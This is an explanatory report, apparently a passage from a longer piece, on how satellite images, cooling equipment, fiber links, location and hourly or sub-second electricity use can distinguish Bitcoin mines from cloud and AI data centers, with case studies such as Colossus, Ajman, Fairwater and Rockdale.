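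Some AI campuses also generate their main power on site, often with natural gas turbines. These are larger than backup generators and have exhaust stacks that look like circles from above. Their absence doesn't prove that a site depends on the grid, because its power plant may be elsewhere. *Quantifying AI data center nitrogen oxide (NOx) emissions from space* (2026) describes Colossus 2, xAI's second Memphis site, which had a computing power demand of nearly 1 GW in July 2026. Its dedicated gas plant is about 1.5 kilometers away, across the state line in Mississippi.

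### Substations

Any site that draws 100 MW from the grid needs a substation, so seeing one doesn't help tell Bitcoin mines, cloud data centers and AI clusters apart. An American substation is usually a flat gray lot with transformers, steel frames and thin metal conductors. In China and the United Arab Emirates, it may be inside a building.

A site's substation can help analysts estimate the site's size, but the Federation of American Scientists warns that a substation beside a data center may serve an unrelated neighbor.

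| Visible feature | Bitcoin mine | Cloud data center | AI campus | Resolution needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Main buildings | Long, narrow sheds with open sides, or rows of containers | Large halls with flat roofs | Large halls with flat roofs, occasionally a reused factory | 10 m for outlines, 50 cm for detail |
| Cooling | Fans in walls; outdoor coolers if the machines are liquid-cooled | Towers or chillers on roofs or beside walls | Towers or chillers, often more for the building's size | 50 cm to recognize, 30 cm to count small fans |
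| Backup generators | Few or none | Regular rows beside the halls | Regular rows, but few at some of the largest sites | 50 cm |
| Substation | Yes | Yes | Yes, sometimes with gas turbines as well | 50 cm |

### Testing Epoch AI's three features on a mine

Epoch AI looks for outdoor cooling equipment, backup generators and a substation, which it says together distinguish modern AI data centers from similar buildings such as warehouses and factories. That is reasonable, because a warehouse has little need for any of them, and few factories have all three in the same arrangement. But a large cloud campus normally has all three too, so they can't show that a data center is for AI.

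A typical air-cooled mine has only the substation, so it correctly fails the test. A liquid-cooled mine also has outdoor coolers. A bitcoin mine in Rockdale, Texas, shows how closely a mine can resemble a data center. SatVu, which sells heat images taken from space, released an image of the mine, drew attention to its cooling systems and substations, and called it a "data centre". *Satellites reveal heat leaking from largest US cryptocurrency mining center* notes that Riot Platforms has a 700 MW mine in Rockdale, which is probably the one in the image.

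Generators are then the only equipment that distinguishes liquid-cooled mines from data centers, but some of the largest AI campuses lack them. A liquid-cooled mine and an AI campus with little backup power could have the same visible equipment. An analyst would then need to look at how the halls are built or, better, find a permit.

### Colossus and Ajman

The Federation of American Scientists published two case studies, one on recognizing equipment and the other on tracking construction. Both concern sites above 50–100 MW, because smaller data centers can occupy ordinary buildings and may lack the usual features.

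In the first case, Colossus, the analyst identified the main hall in an image from October 19, 2025, by its size, white roof, central position and surrounding equipment. The site has both cooling towers and air-cooled chillers, which is an unusual combination. Epoch AI's methods, applied to this equipment, give a capacity of roughly 200 to 500 MW, a wide range that includes the published figure of 300 MW.

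There were also three substations. Memphis's utility had labeled two of them on its own image, with capacities of 8 MW and 150 MW. The third was about as large as the 150 MW one, so the analyst inferred that it could also supply about 150 MW. This matches the utility's announcement that it was building a substation to meet xAI's request for another 150 MW. The inference would be harder at most sites, which lack a nearby substation of known capacity built by the same utility.

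The image also showed 12 gas turbines, within the 15 that xAI had permission to run permanently. Photographs taken from an airplane in April 2025 had shown 35, when xAI had permits for only 15, according to the study. xAI removed the extra turbines after public complaints. Photographs work well here because the question is how many turbines there are, and anyone can check the count.

The Colossus case suggests that a trained person can name the equipment at a known AI campus. The analyst knew from the start what the site was and had helped label satellite images for Epoch AI's database. The study didn't test the harder task of picking Colossus out of a set of unlabeled cloud campuses.

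The second case is a 100 MW data center that the Emirati company Khazna was building in Ajman, in the United Arab Emirates. Images from May 2024 show fenced construction yards five months before Khazna announced the project. In April 2025 Khazna reported that the steel structures were complete. An image from earlier that month shows unfinished foundations, and images from May and June show work on them continuing. The steel was only nearing completion in August. The analyst acknowledges that Khazna may have meant something else by "steel structures". Khazna also changed its schedule. It first planned to have the data center operating by the third quarter of 2025, and later planned to complete an initial phase in December 2026.

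The study concludes from these cases that photographs are better for tracking construction than for finding data centers from scratch or monitoring their operation afterward. Old images are easier to get than new ones, and construction changes large areas of ground, while a finished site hardly changes from month to month apart from the cars in its parking lot. Photographs taken before the roof goes on may also show from the foundations where the rows of racks will go, and an analyst might use that layout to estimate the building's capacity.

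A series of satellite photographs is useful for following the conversion of a Bitcoin mine when the developer demolishes sheds or builds a new hall beside them. It is less useful when the owner refits an existing building from inside. An analyst has to classify a mixed site, such as TeraWulf's Lake Mariner in New York, one building at a time.

### Finding sites from scratch

Koopmanschap and Barten are more optimistic than the Federation of American Scientists about finding unknown sites. They hold that satellites reliably detect data centers above about 10 MW, provided nobody is trying to hide them. Their argument rests on how cooling changes with size:

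- At about 10 MW (10,000 H100s), large cooling towers become economical. Such a data center could fit in about 2,000 square meters, and only 3% of American commercial buildings of up to 18,500 square meters have a cooling tower, so a row of large ones beside a small building is suspicious.
- At about 1 MW, air-cooled chillers are more common. Hospitals, hotels and supermarkets have them too.
- At about 0.1 MW, the whole facility fits in a 12-meter container with ordinary air-conditioning units.

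The 2,000 square meter figure may be too low, since Schneider Electric's 7.4 MW design takes up about 3,500, but even that is small for a building with large cooling towers. A bigger problem is that many large data centers don't have towers. The Abilene campus, at about 147 MW per building, uses air-cooled chillers instead. Towers beside a small building are a good reason to investigate, but an analyst who searched only for them would miss some of the world's largest AI sites.

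Koopmanschap and Barten also cite an image classifier (a program that sorts pictures into categories) that the researcher Joshua Clymer built in 2025. It recognized every data center above 10 MW in its sample and missed all four smaller ones, which ranged from 0.5 to 3.2 MW. This supports their threshold, although they acknowledge that it rests on a single analysis.

The classifier's perfect score above 10 MW means it missed no large data centers in the sample. The score doesn't measure how often the classifier mistakes other buildings for data centers, which matters a great deal in a wide search. Suppose an analyst runs a classifier on a million buildings and it wrongly flags one in a thousand. The resulting 1,000 false alarms would be comparable to the 335 to 1,325 data centers above 10 MW that Pilz and Heim estimated existed worldwide in 2023. The analyst would have to check every flagged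 building by other means, and then sort the real data centers into AI and cloud.

### The dispute over satellites

Researchers who study how to enforce international AI agreements disagree about how much to expect of satellites. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (2024) says that remote sensing, with help from machine learning, can detect potential undeclared data centers from visible, infrared and other signals. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) says that satellite images could help identify hidden AI data centers, especially when inspectors can visit suspicious sites.

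Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, are more skeptical. They think satellites can detect data center construction, and that cooling might help tell data centers from other industrial buildings. But they think satellites are unlikely to distinguish AI data centers from other data centers, and they recommend focusing on tracking AI chips from the factory onward.

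Scher and Thiergart argue that AI developers may not need large sites. If a training run requires 100,000 H100s, a government could split them among 20 data centers of 5,000 each. Each would draw about 6 MW, below the size at which Clymer's classifier worked. Such a run might cost, say, 30% more than one at a single site, which a determined government could afford. Scher and Thiergart grant that AI chips may need distinctive cooling, but expect that a government could hide the difference fairly easily.

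Scher and Thiergart also argue that inspecting data centers in general would waste effort, citing a 2024 estimate that more than 80% of the industry's electricity went to non-AI work. AI's share has grown since then, but the estimate was a good reason at the time to assume that an unidentified data center was not for AI, and no feature visible from orbit would have done much to change that assumption. Scher and Thiergart still favor monitoring data center construction as well as the chips.

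Heim and Pilz were skeptical for a different reason, arguing in late 2024 that satellite images are of limited use for tracking computing power because it is difficult to work out the number of chips, their type or their power consumption, as the Federation of American Scientists reports. The Federation accepts that photographs can't show chips, but defends using them to check visible construction and make broad estimates of capacity. An analyst who estimates capacity by counting the fans on a roof still can't tell how much power the site is using, because a photograph doesn't show how fast the fans are turning.

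Groups that track AI data centers say they don't rely on photographs alone. Epoch AI finds sites through company announcements, news, databases and social media, and checks them against permits and images. For the Abilene campus, it had power capacity figures from six sources, including its cooling model and direct reports. The figures ranged from 139 to 190 MW per building, and it judged 147 MW the most trustworthy. Epoch AI estimates that its database covered 46% of the world's AI computing capacity on December 3, 2026, with a 90% confidence interval of 30% to 79%.

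Satellite images are useful, but the information that a site is for AI usually comes from other sources. 404 Media's *Researchers Are Hunting America for Hidden Datacenters* quotes a note in which Epoch AI concludes that 110,000 Nvidia GB200 chips were running at a site, partly because its turbines looked connected and partly because of Musk's posts. The photograph was evidence that the power was ready, but it could not have shown which model of chip was installed.

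Trackers mostly study companies that file permits and like to announce their projects, while Scher and Thiergart worry about a government that would hide its sites and publish no permits. The trackers' success with these companies is therefore weak evidence about whether they could find a hidden government site.

Neither side offers a way to tell training from inference in a photograph. Epoch AI's entry for Google's Omaha site estimates 237 MW of current IT power and lists the chip types the site probably holds. But it marks the user, Google DeepMind, as "speculative", so what the chips are doing is even less certain.

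### Amazon's missing fans

Amazon's standard data centers are the clearest case of AI sites that can't be identified by the usual features. They can hold tens of thousands of AI chips without obvious outdoor fans, so an observer who required outdoor cooling would reject them. An observer who recognized them as data centers still couldn't use fans to estimate their size, and Epoch AI says its cooling model does not currently cover them.

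Epoch AI used a different method to identify one group of these buildings, in Madison County, Mississippi. It learned from *The New York Times* that Amazon had data centers in the county. Its researchers then searched satellite images of the area and found a large patch of newly cleared land with buildings that could be data centers. Their design matched that of an Amazon data center the researchers had already identified in Indiana.

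The match was good evidence that the buildings were Amazon's but much weaker evidence that they were used for AI, because a company can put ordinary servers in one copy of a standard building and AI chips in another. The method also requires a known example for comparison, so it works best for companies that repeat their designs and worst for newcomers or converted Bitcoin mines.

### Fairwater's 1.5 gigawatts

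Epoch AI's first estimate for Fairwater, a Microsoft AI data center in Wisconsin, was too high. The researchers mistook large fans for those of evaporative cooling towers and used the cooling-tower model, which gave 1.5 GW. They recognized this as unrealistic for a building of that size and later learned that the fans belonged to air-cooled condensers, which release heat into the air without evaporating water.

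The difference matters so much because evaporation lets the same stream of air carry away far more heat. The 14 fans at Google's Omaha building account for about 15 MW each. For a dry cooler, the formula for air cooling gives a rough comparison. A fan 5.5 meters across that moves air at 8 meters per second, and warms it by 15°C, removes about

1.2 × 190 cubic meters per second × 15°C ≈ 3,400 kW

or 3.4 MW. On these assumptions, mistaking one kind of fan for the other inflates the estimate more than fourfold, enough to turn a building of 340 MW into one of 1.5 GW.

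The researchers noticed the error only because the answer was absurd. A similar mistake affecting a quarter of a site's cooling units would nearly double the estimate, and the result might still look plausible for a dense AI building. Epoch AI now stresses identifying the type of cooling before counting fans, and compares the result with permits, chip counts and other evidence where available.

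## Fiber connections and location

Bitcoin mines, cloud data centers and AI training clusters can have the same outdoor equipment, but they move very different amounts of data. Most of this data travels through optical fiber, thin strands of glass that carry signals as light. A link's bandwidth is the amount of data it can carry per second, and its latency is the delay before the data arrives. Over long distances, latency depends mostly on the length of the cable, because light in fiber covers about 200 km per millisecond.

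### A mine's internet connection

A 100 MW bitcoin mine needs no more bandwidth than many households buy. The mining pool sends each machine a job describing the block to work on. The machine sends back "shares", guesses that usually fall short of winning a block but prove that it is working. *Hardening Stratum, the Bitcoin Pool Mining Protocol* (Recabarren and Carbunar, 2017) explains that pools adjust the difficulty of a share to each machine's speed, so a faster machine doesn't have to send more of them. The messages are also small, averaging about 100 bytes in the older version of the Stratum protocol and 48 in the newer one, according to Stratum V2's *SV2 in Detail*.

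Bitmain's *Network Bandwidth and Load*, a help page from a leading maker of mining machines, has a simple rule:

bandwidth (Mbps) = number of machines ÷ 150

According to Bitmain's *S21, Specifications*, one S21 machine draws 3,500 watts, so 100 MW can power about 28,600 of them. They need

28,600 ÷ 150 ≈ 190 Mbps

This rule leaves a margin. Bitmain's *Precautions for Use* estimates that a machine uses 500 megabytes a month, an average of only 44 Mbps for the whole mine. ServeTheHome's *We answer how much bandwidth crypto mining uses with 1000 miners* independently found a figure similar to the rule: 10 Mbps was enough for about 1,000 machines, though most of them mined other currencies. ServeTheHome adds that a mine can use a cellular connection, which helps explain how miners can set up beside remote power plants.

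The destination of a mine's traffic is better evidence than its volume. Recabarren and Carbunar point out that anyone with an internet provider's logs can recognize mining from the pools' well-known addresses, without reading any messages. Encrypting the messages, as the newer protocol does, doesn't hide where they go. A miner could hide the destination by sending everything through a relay. Otherwise, a provider, or a government that can demand its logs, could identify a mine with some confidence, but outside researchers rarely have such logs.

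### Cloud regions

Cloud companies group their data centers into regions. Amazon's cloud business, AWS, builds each region from at least three "availability zones", each with one or more data centers and its own power and network connections. The zones in a region are up to 100 km (60 miles) apart, according to AWS's *Availability Zones*. At that distance, one storm or power failure is unlikely to hit two zones, but a database can still store each change in both before confirming it to the customer.

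Every such change has to wait for a message to go to the other zone and back. Microsoft aims for a round trip of less than about 2 milliseconds between zones in its cloud, Azure. That would limit the cable between two zones to about 200 km, even if switches and other equipment added no delay. AWS also places some servers closer to large groups of customers, for games and other work that needs very short delays.

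The cloud therefore needs a lot of fiber even without AI, and AWS's worldwide network has nearly 20 million km of it. High-capacity fiber helps distinguish a cloud or AI data center from a pure Bitcoin mine, but it does little to tell cloud and AI data centers apart.

### Inside a training campus

The fastest network at an AI site is inside the campus. According to Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI's power problem?*, a GB200 rack has 72 ports of 400 Gbps each for communication with the rest of the cluster, or 28.8 terabits per second (Tbps) in total. One rack's ports can therefore carry about 150,000 times as much data as the internet connection of a 100 MW mine.

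Large clusters extend this network across several buildings. *Training LLMs with Fault Tolerant HSDP on 100,000 GPUs* (Salpekar, Varma and colleagues, 2026) describes how Meta does this. Communication between chips in different buildings has 30 times the latency of communication within a rack, so Meta trains several copies of the model and keeps each copy within one building. Chips that share a copy exchange data constantly over short links, and the copies combine their results less often over longer ones. The links between buildings can carry only about 36% of what the chips could send at full speed.

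Seeing workers lay thick bundles of cable between two halls is some evidence of a shared cluster, although cloud companies also connect their buildings. An observer could tell the difference from the switches, but those are indoors.

### Training across several campuses

Developers can train one model across several campuses by giving each campus a copy of the model and its own share of the training data. After each step, the campuses exchange the changes they have calculated, combine them and update every copy. The required bandwidth depends on the size of the model and the time available for the exchange.

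Epoch AI worked through an extreme example, a 10 GW training run spread over 23 sites in the eastern United States. It assumed a model with 72 trillion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts), 4,800 km of fiber, and links of 6 petabits (6,000 Tbps) per second between neighboring sites. At 16 bits per parameter, sending the changes takes

72 trillion × 16 bits ÷ 6,000 Tbps ≈ 0.19 seconds

The distance adds about 0.02 seconds. Each step takes about 5 seconds of computing, so the exchange would slow training by less than 5% even if the chips sat idle during it.

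The links in this example have 30 times the capacity of MAREA, a transatlantic cable, yet Epoch AI estimates that the network would add less than 1% to the cost of building the data centers. *GeoPipe* (2025), which proposes a way to train over slower links, calls dedicated high-bandwidth networks between data centers impractical because they are expensive and use capacity inefficiently. Both may be right at different scales. The $410 million that Epoch AI estimates is minor for a 10 GW project, but a group linking two modest clusters might not be able to justify even a small fraction of it.

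*Modeling the Impact of Fiber Latency on Compute-Communication Overlap* (2026) simulated up to 8,192 chips and found that the best distance between two clusters was 10 to 100 km. AWS leaves about the same distance between its zones, which makes training clusters and cloud data centers hard to tell apart by distance. SemiAnalysis, a research firm, describes three Google sites around Council Bluffs, Iowa, and Omaha, Nebraska, that are about 15 miles apart, with another about 50 miles away. Google was upgrading the area with high-bandwidth fiber, but it also runs a lot of traditional computing there, so a new cable between two of these sites could be for cloud storage, AI training or both.

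Longer links are possible. According to Epoch AI, Nvidia tested training a 340-billion-parameter model across two data centers 1,000 km apart. *Scale-across AI*, in which the networking supplier DriveNets describes its own product, reports that the AI hosting company WhiteFiber joined data centers 83 km apart into one cluster. *Distributed and Decentralised Training* (2025) reports that OpenAI trained GPT-4.5 across several data centers, but the distances between them aren't public.

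Newer training methods need much less bandwidth. *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* (2026) compares one such method with ordinary training for a 5-billion-parameter model trained across two data centers. With one-second steps, ordinary training needs 183 Gbps between the sites to keep the chips busy 90% of the time. The new method needs 3 Gbps, or 0.75 Gbps if the sites compress what they send. With five-second steps and compression, it needs 0.15 Gbps, less than the mine's 0.19 Gbps.

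| Link | Bandwidth (Gbps) | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| 100 MW mine to its pools | 0.19 | Bitmain's rule |
| Two sites training a 5-billion-parameter model, new method | 0.15–3 | *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* |
| The same two sites, ordinary method | 37–183 | *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* |
| One GB200 rack to the rest of its cluster | 28,800 | Epoch AI |
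| Neighboring sites in a 10 GW training run | 6,000,000 | Epoch AI |

Five billion parameters is small by current standards. A model with a trillion would need roughly 200 times the 0.15 Gbps if its steps took as long, but that is still only about 30 Gbps, which is modest for a large data center. The lack of an exceptional fiber link is therefore weak evidence that two sites aren't training a model together, and no evidence about whether a site trains models by itself.

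### Microsoft's dedicated AI network

The best-documented link between AI campuses joins Microsoft's Fairwater sites in Wisconsin and Atlanta, which are roughly 700 miles apart according to SiliconANGLE (2025). Microsoft's *Infinite scale* (2025) describes a dedicated optical network, the "AI WAN", that also connects them to older AI supercomputers. Data Center Frontier's *Microsoft’s Fairwater Atlanta and the Rise of the Distributed AI Supercomputer* adds that this network doesn't carry general cloud traffic. Even along a straight cable, a round trip between the two sites would take about 11 milliseconds, more than five times Azure's latency target between zones, so they couldn't serve as zones of one cloud region.

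That is good evidence that the link is for AI, but not that the sites train one model together. Microsoft says the network will allow training jobs too large for one site, but also that it can move many kinds of AI work between sites, including fine-tuning and producing synthetic training data. Microsoft doesn't mention a completed training run across both sites in its announcement.

Microsoft reports that it added over 120,000 "fiber miles" in a year. The industry usually counts each strand in a cable separately, so the length of cable laid may be much shorter. A single 700-mile cable with 172 strands, for example, would contain about 120,000 fiber miles. According to Microsoft's *From Wisconsin to Atlanta*, some of the network's fiber was years old and came from earlier purchases. SiliconANGLE mistakenly placed all 120,000 miles inside the Atlanta facility, as if they were part of the cluster's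 internal network.

Contracts with telecommunications carriers can reveal plans to connect data centers before the fiber carries any data. Transformer's *Decentralized training isn't a policy nightmare — yet* quotes Dylan Patel, the founder of SemiAnalysis, as saying that Microsoft has signed fiber deals worth more than $10 billion to connect its data centers. That is over 24 times Epoch AI's estimate for its hypothetical network. The deals may cover many more routes and years of service, but the difference is a reason to suspect that Epoch AI's figure is low. The company-wide total doesn't show which campuses the fiber will reach.

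### Fiber and the conversion of mines

A mine that already has good fiber is easier to convert to AI hosting. Core Scientific chose which mines to convert partly by how close they were to major cities and fiber lines. The company says it looked for "strong network connectivity" when it first selected its sites and typically built them with enough fiber for a high-performance data center. It wrote this after turning to AI, when it had a reason to present its old mines as suitable. If the description is accurate, some mines had far more fiber than mining required, and an observer who found that fiber could have wrongly concluded that they were already AI sites.

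Fiber is probably better at predicting when a mine will be ready for AI than whether it ever will be. Core Scientific now plans to convert all of its capacity within about three years, including remote sites such as Pecos, Texas, and Grand Forks, North Dakota. The cost of new fiber helps explain why distance isn't a permanent obstacle. Epoch AI puts underground installation at about $53,000 per km, plus $6,700 for a cable with 120 pairs of strands and its casing. For a mine 50 km from the nearest suitable line, that is

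50 × ($53,000 + $6,700) ≈ $3 million

Adding a second fiber route, so that one digging accident can't disconnect the site, would bring the total cost to about $6 million. Epoch AI estimates that a 100 MW AI data center costs 200 times as much, even without its servers and networking equipment. Permits and agreements with landowners could cause delays out of proportion to the price.

New high-capacity fiber to an existing Bitcoin mine is a good early sign of conversion to a data center, because even 28,600 mining machines don't need it. It doesn't show whether the next tenant will run AI or ordinary cloud services.

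### What outsiders can see of a fiber network

Most evidence of fiber connections is in documents. A company that digs along a public road usually needs a permit, which may show the route. Carriers announce new lines to attract customers, and public companies sometimes describe their connections to investors, as Core Scientific does. People nearby may see crews digging trenches or drilling under roads.

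Satellite photographs are less useful. A cable trench is often less than a meter wide, so it is at most two pixels across at 50-centimeter resolution, and the crew soon fills it in. A fresh scar across a field or forest may stay visible longer, but a water pipe or power cable could also have left it.

Some new links require no digging, because carriers often lay more strands than they need and leave the rest unused as "dark fiber". *Distributed and Decentralised Training* cites analysis suggesting that the largest cloud companies could use the vast amount of dark fiber in the United States to train models across distant sites. They would mainly have to install equipment, almost all of it indoors, at the ends of the cable and at relay stations along it.

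Even an observer who finds a cable won't know how much data it carries. In Epoch AI's example, one pair of strands carries 51.2 Tbps, about 270,000 times what the Bitcoin mine requires, but the same pair could carry only the mine's traffic. If a company runs a private network between its campuses, no outside internet provider has logs of the traffic.

### Location as evidence

AI developers now want the same kinds of remote sites beside power plants as bitcoin miners. The 23 sites in Epoch AI's example are next to gas power plants with 300 to 800 MW of spare capacity, much like the underused plants that attract miners. Epoch AI also cites a 1.8 GW campus that Crusoe and the energy company Tallgrass are building in Wyoming, with room to grow to 10 GW. A remote location still makes ordinary cloud computing less likely, but it is no longer strong evidence for mining over AI.

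Location is more informative when an observer knows who owns the site. Suppose AWS builds a 500 MW campus 300 km from its nearest other data center. The campus is too far away to be another zone in an existing region, and a new region would need at least two more zones nearby. If AWS shows no sign of building them, AI becomes more likely, although it could also use the site for backups and archives. A site close to a company's other data centers could still be used for AI, as Google has AI chips in the middle of its cloud network around Council Bluffs and Omaha.

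Distance from users also does not show that an AI site is for training. A distance of 1,000 km adds about 10 milliseconds to a round trip, which matters in a fast-paced video game but is hardly noticeable when a chatbot takes several seconds to write its answer. An operator can therefore serve many users from a remote campus, or train a model on the edge of a city if it can get enough power there.

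## Electricity use and heat over time

Bitcoin miners switch off their machines when electricity costs more than the bitcoin they would earn, while owners of AI chips usually keep them running. Hourly power records can therefore help to tell mines from data centers. A training cluster's power also rises and falls within each second as its chips compute and then exchange results. Photographs and permits can't distinguish training from other AI work, but a meter that takes many readings per second may be able to.

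### Mines and the price of power

Miners compare what a machine earns with what its electricity costs. The earnings depend on hashprice, the expected revenue per day from a computing speed of one trillion hashes per second. A machine breaks even at

break-even price ($/MWh) = hashprice ÷ (0.000024 × joules per trillion hashes)

A one-watt load uses 0.000024 megawatt-hours (MWh) in a day. At a hashprice of $0.15, an old machine that uses 80 joules per trillion hashes breaks even at $78 per MWh, and a newer one that uses 30 joules breaks even at $208. If hashprice falls to $0.05, the newer machine's break-even price drops to $69. A mine with a mix of machines should therefore shut down in stages as power gets more expensive, starting with the least efficient.

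*Hashprice moderates the electricity demand response of Bitcoin miners* (Majumder, 2026) analyzed the hourly load of mines in three zones of the Texas power market in 2021 and 2022. Between noon and 7 p.m. from June to September, the mines used about 9% less power than otherwise expected in 2021 and about 39% less in 2022, after adjustments for growth, weather and the calendar.

Miners in Texas have a special reason to switch off at those times, because a large customer's transmission charges for the next year depend on how much electricity it uses during the system's monthly peaks from June to September. Nobody knows exactly when a peak will come, so a miner who wants to avoid the charges has to switch off on many hot afternoons. Majumder found that mining load fell as the system approached a peak, even after accounting for the price of electricity at the time.

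Miners' response to electricity prices also depends on hashprice, the revenue they earn per unit of computing power. In Majumder's preferred model, once electricity is expensive enough for miners to respond at all, a further 10% rise in its price cuts their load by about 5% when hashprice is at its 25th percentile, about 3% at the median, and close to zero at the 75th percentile. When mining pays very well, a mine may keep running through a price peak, and its hourly electricity use could look much like a data center's.

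The Texas grid operator, ERCOT, includes this behavior in its planning. According to *Expected Revenue, Risk, and Grid Impact of Bitcoin Mining* (2025), ERCOT's March 2025 assessment assumed that mines break even at $80.26 per MWh and drop to about 5% of their maximum load when the price is higher. Majumder's results suggest that one fixed price is too simple, because the break-even price moves with hashprice and differs from machine to machine.

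*Large Loads* (Meier, Wright and colleagues, 2026), a study by a task force of grid engineers, reports that a mine's load varies little under normal conditions because its owner wants to run as much as possible. Most mines in Texas take part in an ERCOT program that pays them to switch off when power is scarce, so even an owner with a cheap fixed-price contract has a reason to stop.

How far the load drops and how quickly it recovers also help identify a mine. Most mines can cut their load to 1–2% of the site's total, which runs cooling, heating and basic equipment. Some owners prefer to keep 20% running but can go down to 5% if necessary. A mine can go from 1% to full power in 20 seconds to 20 minutes. If a 100 MW load stays flat for days, falls to 5 MW when the electricity price spikes and returns to 100 MW soon after the price drops, it is very likely a mine.

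### Daily patterns at cloud and AI sites

Meier and colleagues report that ERCOT has also compared the data centers on its grid by purpose. The load of cloud computing sites follows demand across the whole system, while that of cloud storage sites is steadier. Cloud computing sites therefore tend to draw the most power when total demand is highest, including on Texas summer afternoons, when many mines are off.

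A training cluster's electricity use is less likely to follow the time of day, because no users are waiting for its results. Its load may stay high for days and then fall suddenly when a job ends or a machine fails. Meier and colleagues estimate that a failure can cut the active load by 30% to 50%, and that a training job may stop and restart tens of times a day.

Most of these interruptions would be hard to see in hourly data. If a 100 MW cluster loses 40% of its load for six minutes, the average for that hour falls by only 4 MW. The timing would still help distinguish the cluster from a mine, since equipment failures don't depend on the price of electricity. An analyst with several months of hourly records could check whether a site's dips coincide with price peaks.

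Inference is harder to tell from cloud computing because electricity use in both follows user demand. A steady load is also ambiguous, since it could come from a training cluster, a storage site or a mine during a month of cheap power. Hourly electricity records are good evidence for telling mines from data centers when prices vary enough to make miners respond, but weak evidence for telling AI from cloud computing.

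### AI sites that can reduce their load

Epoch AI's figure of $26 million for servers and networking per megawatt of IT power gives a rough idea of how expensive electricity must be before an AI developer saves money by switching off. If that equipment lasts five years, each hour of use costs

$26 million ÷ (5 × 8,760 hours) ≈ $590 per megawatt

If an owner's chips earn at least what they cost, switching them off would lose money whenever electricity costs less than about $590 per MWh, which is seven times ERCOT's break-even price for Bitcoin mines.

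Sites also reduce load for reasons other than price. Meier and colleagues observe that more grid operators and regulators now require large customers to be able to cut their use, shift work to another region or accept curtailment in an emergency. The Texas rule for sites above 75 MW lets owners run backup generators instead. A site that switches to its own generators looks the same from the grid as one that turns off its computers.

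Software for making AI sites' power use flexible is also improving. Emerald AI, Nvidia, the utility Salt River Project and the research institute EPRI ran a small test in Phoenix, Arizona, of software that reduced a cluster's power use by pausing jobs and slowing chips. Meier and colleagues consider training a promising source of flexibility and describe Google's efforts to spread training jobs over time.

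Colocation sites are less flexible because the tenant decides what to run and the landlord has often promised a minimum uptime. Many converted mines now have AI tenants, so a mining company may give up much of its flexibility when it signs a lease. If a site's load used to fall at every peak in electricity prices but stops doing so for months while hashprice is low, the site has probably changed its use.

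A dip on a hot afternoon is therefore weaker evidence of mining than it was a few years ago. The reason for the dip matters more. An AI site may cut its load a few times a year at a utility's request, whereas a mine may do so whenever the price of electricity passes $80. A deep dip also suggests mining, unless the site has generators, because an AI operator would usually want to keep its most urgent work running.

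### Who has hourly records

Utilities and grid operators can see how much power each large customer uses, but outsiders usually can't. Meier and colleagues point out that data center owners rarely disclose their load, and even Majumder had only totals for whole zones. Texas requires certain mines above 75 MW to report their expected peak demand and the share they can interrupt. According to *Expected Revenue, Risk, and Grid Impact of Bitcoin Mining*, those reports don't include the price at which a mine would switch off.

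Researchers can learn some things from public grid data, but they can't use it to identify the type of an unknown site. Golden, Balasubramanian and Balasubramanian (2026), in *Certificates without Electrons?*, compared areas around AI developers' data centers with similar areas elsewhere, before and after the release of large AI models. They estimate that AI activity added the equivalent of 0.5 to 1 power outages per year nearby. They needed a list of data centers to start with, and an average over many places can't show what any one building contains.

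### The heat image of Rockdale

Outsiders can gauge a site's activity from its heat without help from the owner or the utility. A thermal camera on a satellite can measure the temperature of roofs, coolers and transformers.

SatVu released its heat image of the bitcoin mine at Rockdale, Texas, in December 2025. Each pixel is 3.5 meters across, so a hall measuring 200 by 50 meters is about 57 by 14 pixels. At that resolution an analyst can compare halls, rows of coolers and parts of an electrical yard, but not individual small fans. SatVu reports that the image shows which parts of the site were running and which were dormant.

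Heat images are useful because an ordinary photograph can't show whether a finished building is in use. If half the coolers at a 700 MW site are cold, an analyst shouldn't assume the site is using 700 MW. A series of heat images could also show when a new hall starts up, which may be months after the builders finish the roof.

The temperature of the equipment doesn't reveal what kind of computers a site has, though. In Schneider Electric's design for Nvidia GB200 chips, the building's water reaches 47°C on its way to the outdoor coolers. Air that enters a Bitcoin mine at 30°C and warms by 15°C leaves at a similar temperature, 45°C. The same computers can look warmer or cooler depending on the weather and the size of the coolers. SatVu doesn't claim that its image can distinguish a mine from other sites.

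A mine that has switched off for an hour can also look like an unfinished or failed project, so an analyst would need to know the local electricity price when the satellite passed over. With enough images, the analyst could check whether the halls go cold whenever power is expensive, which would be evidence of mining. Hourly meter readings allow the same test, but satellite images would provide far fewer observations.

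The age of an image also matters. SatVu advertised "near-real-time" activity, but *Satellites reveal heat leaking from largest US cryptocurrency mining center* explains that the Rockdale image most likely dates from 2023, because the satellite that took such images failed that December. SatVu planned to launch a replacement in 2026. A heat image from 2023 is good evidence of what was running then, but not now, especially as Rockdale's owner has since turned part of the site over to AI hosting.

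### Why training power rises and falls about once a second

Over seconds, the difference between training and other work can be much larger. All the chips in a training job go through each step together. Meier and colleagues divide the computing into four phases:

1. The chips run training data through the model to make predictions, and their power rises.
2. They measure the errors in those predictions, and their power falls.
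3. They work backward through the model to find how each of its numbers contributed to the errors, and their power rises again.
4. They adjust the numbers, and their power falls.

Between training steps, the chips exchange results, and many of them use less power while they wait than when they compute. Thousands of chips follow the same schedule, so the whole building's power use drops and recovers with each step.

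Ko and Zhu (2025) modeled this cycle from published measurements in *Wide-Area Power System Oscillations from Large-Scale AI Workloads*. In the model, power falls by around 30% during the exchange, computing takes up 55% to 80% of each step, and the cycle repeats about once a second (1 hertz, or Hz). A cluster whose chips draw 100 MW would swing by about 30 MW every second. Ko and Zhu also cite reports from grid monitors that link real AI data centers to oscillations near 1 Hz.

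How fast the power swings depends on the size of the AI model, the amount of data in each training step and the network. *A Pre-Dispatch Resonance Safety Criterion for AI Training Clusters* (2026) gives a range of 0.2 to 3 Hz, or steps lasting from a third of a second to five seconds, with swings of tens of megawatts per data center. *Switching-Reference Voltage Control for Distribution Systems with AI-Training Data Centers* (2026) puts the largest swings at hundreds of megawatts. *Forced Oscillations in Power Systems Induced by Data Centers Hosting AI Workloads* (2026) also describes faster fluctuations, of 5 to 30 Hz, while the chips are computing.

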